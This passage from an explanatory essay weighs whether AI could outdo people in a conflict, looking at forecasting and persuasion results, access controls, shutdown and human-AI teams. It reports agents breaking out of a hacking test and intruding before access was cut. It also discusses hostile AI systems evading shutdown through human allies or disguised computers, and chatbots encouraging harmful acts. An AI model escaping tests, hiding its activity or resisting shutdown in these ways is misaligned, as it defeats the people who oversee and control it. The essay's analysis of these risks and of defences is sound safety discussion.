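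Ordinary forecasters are not at the limit of accuracy, since some people do better. Sotala reports that in the first year of a large American forecasting project, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 and the other participants 0.37 (lower is better). These scores don't show how much better than the superforecasters it is possible to do.

The 2026 results have not contradicted the prediction. AI won the Metaculus Cup against individuals, and not all the questions were geopolitical. It only matched Metaculus's ten professionals, a trained team of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor described. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* claimed that the prediction was already being falsified, but its evidence was that superforecasters still led by about 20% and that AI might catch up by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute has since claimed that AI and superforecasters are equal, earlier than that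 projection, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for equality.

Whether AI keeps improving will test the prediction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the prediction will look much stronger if AI levels off around the best human performance, and that a decisive answer is likely within about two years. Even then, the two sides could disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. The human side is also getting harder to define because top forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future.

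Conditional questions matter more in a conflict, where a commander wants to know what will happen if he cuts a supply line or accepts a truce. Researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at this kind of forecast. None of the tournaments tested whether forecasters could cope with an enemy trying to mislead them.

### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. They already knew of an experiment in which participants could lose a £20 bonus by giving it to charity, but objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to the small donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and people give up nothing when they change their opinion about a policy.

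The study counts strongly against the broader claim that AI can't out-persuade skilled people in conversation, but it doesn't test the narrower prediction. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* points to people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and to a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that AI can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show that it is better at this than a human manipulator, which is what the prediction concerns. An experiment to test this directly would be unethical.

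Even if the prediction is correct, that offers limited protection in Karnofsky's scenario. An AI with money could hire people to rent servers or buy property. Accepting a well-paid job isn't obviously against anyone's interest, and the people hired might not know who they were working for.

### Changing the rules, cutting access and using AI

A losing chess player can't change the board, but people in a conflict can disconnect a network, send orders on paper or move equipment to places an AI system has no data on. Such changes may do the most damage to systems that learned under one set of conditions. Yudkowsky would rather prevent a conflict with AI altogether, through international agreements that states would ultimately back with force.

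AI systems can leave the expected rules behind too, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their hacking test.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on limiting what AI systems can access. They recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, building in automatic shut-offs and having simpler, more reliable AI systems supervise the more capable ones. They don't want to require a person to approve every action, because that person would either start approving everything without thinking or lose to competitors who had dropped the requirement.

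Karnofsky doubts that people could simply switch off hostile systems. The systems might have human allies running servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be working normally. At Hugging Face, the agents got in before defenders cut off their access. Shutting down AI would also do more damage as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on it.

Cutting a system's communications can encourage its builders to make it more independent. RAND's *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) describes this problem in Ukraine, where the most logical response to better jamming of small drones is to build ones that can recognise a target and decide to attack after losing contact with their operators. A defence that works against remotely controlled weapons may therefore lead to weapons that people can't call back.

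An essay on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory argues that conflict differs from a chess match because people can use AI too, rather than having to play alone. It distinguishes AI tools that pursue only short-term goals from systems that plan their own long-term strategies. A program that looks for flaws in a piece of code and then stops could help defenders without having any reason to join a wider plot. Karnofsky's argument is most worrying if people depend on systems that plan long-term, because those might side with the attackers.

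Most of the contests in the table put AI alone against people alone, so they can't show how well people would do with such help. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should test teams of people and AI instead. They point out that researchers testing for dangerous uses, such as designing a biological weapon, already have to consider what a person could do with the model, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

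Adding AI to a team doesn't always make it stronger. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust. In another study, improving an AI's standalone accuracy could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. But in one of the studies they cite, teams of people and AI judged the quality of medical evidence better than either did alone.

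Hacking contests such as Hack The Box's, where many human teams used agents, come closest to testing people using AI against AI working alone. But both sides were racing to solve the same challenges, and neither tried to stop the other.
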